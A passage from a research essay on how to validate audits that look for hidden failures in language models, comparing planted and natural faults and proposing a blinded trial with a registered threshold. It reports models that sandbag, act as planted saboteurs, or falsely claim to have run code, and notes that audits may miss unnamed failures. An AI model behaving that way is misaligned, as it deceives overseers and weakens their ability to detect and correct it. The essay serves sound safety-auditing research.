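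Planted failures can therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and an auditor can't correct for this by subtracting some fixed amount from the detection rate. It would help to check the planted models properly. In Wang and colleagues' review of 11 earlier projects, all had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. (Sheshadri and colleagues do report some checks on whether their models still follow instructions.)

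One partial remedy is to have someone other than the auditor choose the failures, as in the LIGO search and Taylor and colleagues' game. The auditor then can't tune the audit to them, but the failures still depend on somebody's imagination. A red team that is trying to win may also plant failures that are harder to find than accidental ones.

Auditors can also develop the audit on some families of failure and test it on others. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on six of the 14 behaviours and left the other eight for the final evaluation. This design makes it possible to compare the two groups, but the overall success rates combine them, so they don't show how much worse the tools do on unfamiliar behaviours.

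The third is to use failures that arose naturally. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on planted and natural failures. They trained a small random share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour, hidden in some unusual context, should start to show it more readily than one that doesn't.

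The first test compared five models that had planted failures with five healthy counterparts. Ten other techniques brought out the behaviour about equally often in both groups, but the new method distinguished the two models in every pair. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, although those seven were chosen because the behaviour was already fairly clear.

The natural failure tested was in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way of running any. Another group had discovered this behaviour through a large search over prompts. Training 5% of the adjustable weights brought it out 64% as strongly as training all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had looked for but not found, the figure was 0%. The method also worked on Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express apparent distress in long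 conversations.

This is good evidence that a result can carry over from planted to natural failures, but it comes from only two natural ones. The best share of weights to train also changed, from 3–10% for most of the first planted models to 10–20% for the AuditBench models and 15–25% for distinguishing Gemma from other models. An auditor who had fixed the share at 5% after the first experiment could have missed Gemma's distress when comparing it with other models. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't find a failure that nobody has named. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

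There is also evidence in the other direction. In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In January, its audit had caught all three planted saboteurs, though the models and the fault were different. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The tests should help if the same fault returns, but that fault is now a named one, so they don't show how well the audit would detect another unnamed failure.

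Audits sometimes find failures that nobody planted. The red-teaming agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found unexpected behaviour in Claude 4. But such discoveries don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other failures the audit missed.

### Testing a frozen threshold

A trial that includes healthy models and models with planted failures can measure both false alarms and misses at the threshold the auditor will use in real audits.

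1. An outside team makes the models. They give the healthy ones as much extra training as the faulty ones, but on harmless material, and confirm that every planted fault really occurs.
2. The auditor develops the audit on a few families of failure, then registers the score, the threshold and the number of flags that raises an alarm.
3. The outside team hands over models from the remaining families, mixed with healthy ones, without saying how many there are of each.
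4. The auditor audits every model exactly as registered, and the outside team counts the alarms in each group.

The healthy models are as important as the faulty ones. In the earlier example, the audit had a 92% chance of raising an alarm about a healthy model because its answers were slightly longer and more technical. Testing the audit on healthy models with new but harmless habits would expose such false alarms before they affected a real release. These models could also serve as the comparison models in a lineup. The AUROCs from the quirky models can't replace this test, because they don't show whether a whole audit would raise an alarm.

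For example, suppose the trial has 30 planted and 30 healthy models, and the audit raises an alarm on 24 of the planted ones and one of the healthy ones. The estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% lower bound of about 64%, and the estimated false alarm rate is about 3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 15%. Sixty full audits would therefore be enough to rule out a useless procedure, but not to confirm that the threshold achieves the 2.7% false alarm rate calculated for the registered plan.

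An auditor who changes the threshold after learning which models were faulty needs new models to test it.

No trial of the whole procedure appears to have been published. Taylor and colleagues came closest, using models with planted faults, healthy models, a blinded blue team and numerical thresholds. But they applied the thresholds to probabilities given by people, not to an anomaly score calibrated on reference data, and the blue team knew that the fault was sandbagging. Treutlein and colleagues also used both faulty and healthy models, but their auditor reached his verdicts by reading and judgement, and he too knew what kind of fault to look for.

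Auditors in these games also know they are being tested. Two of the five models in Taylor and colleagues' game were faulty, as were three of the five in Treutlein and colleagues'. Auditors who expect that many faults will probably be more suspicious than in a routine audit, which could raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A developer could avoid this by copying LIGO. In a few real audits, a small group would secretly replace the release candidate with a version containing a planted failure. The group would record the swap in a sealed envelope and open it only after the auditors had given their verdict. The developer would then have to audit the real candidate as well, which would add time before the release.

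Each planted failure can also test the same people only once. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human teams can't repeat a game after learning the answer, whereas an AI agent can start again with no memory of the answer. But the people who improve the agent will remember it, so they will also need new planted failures.
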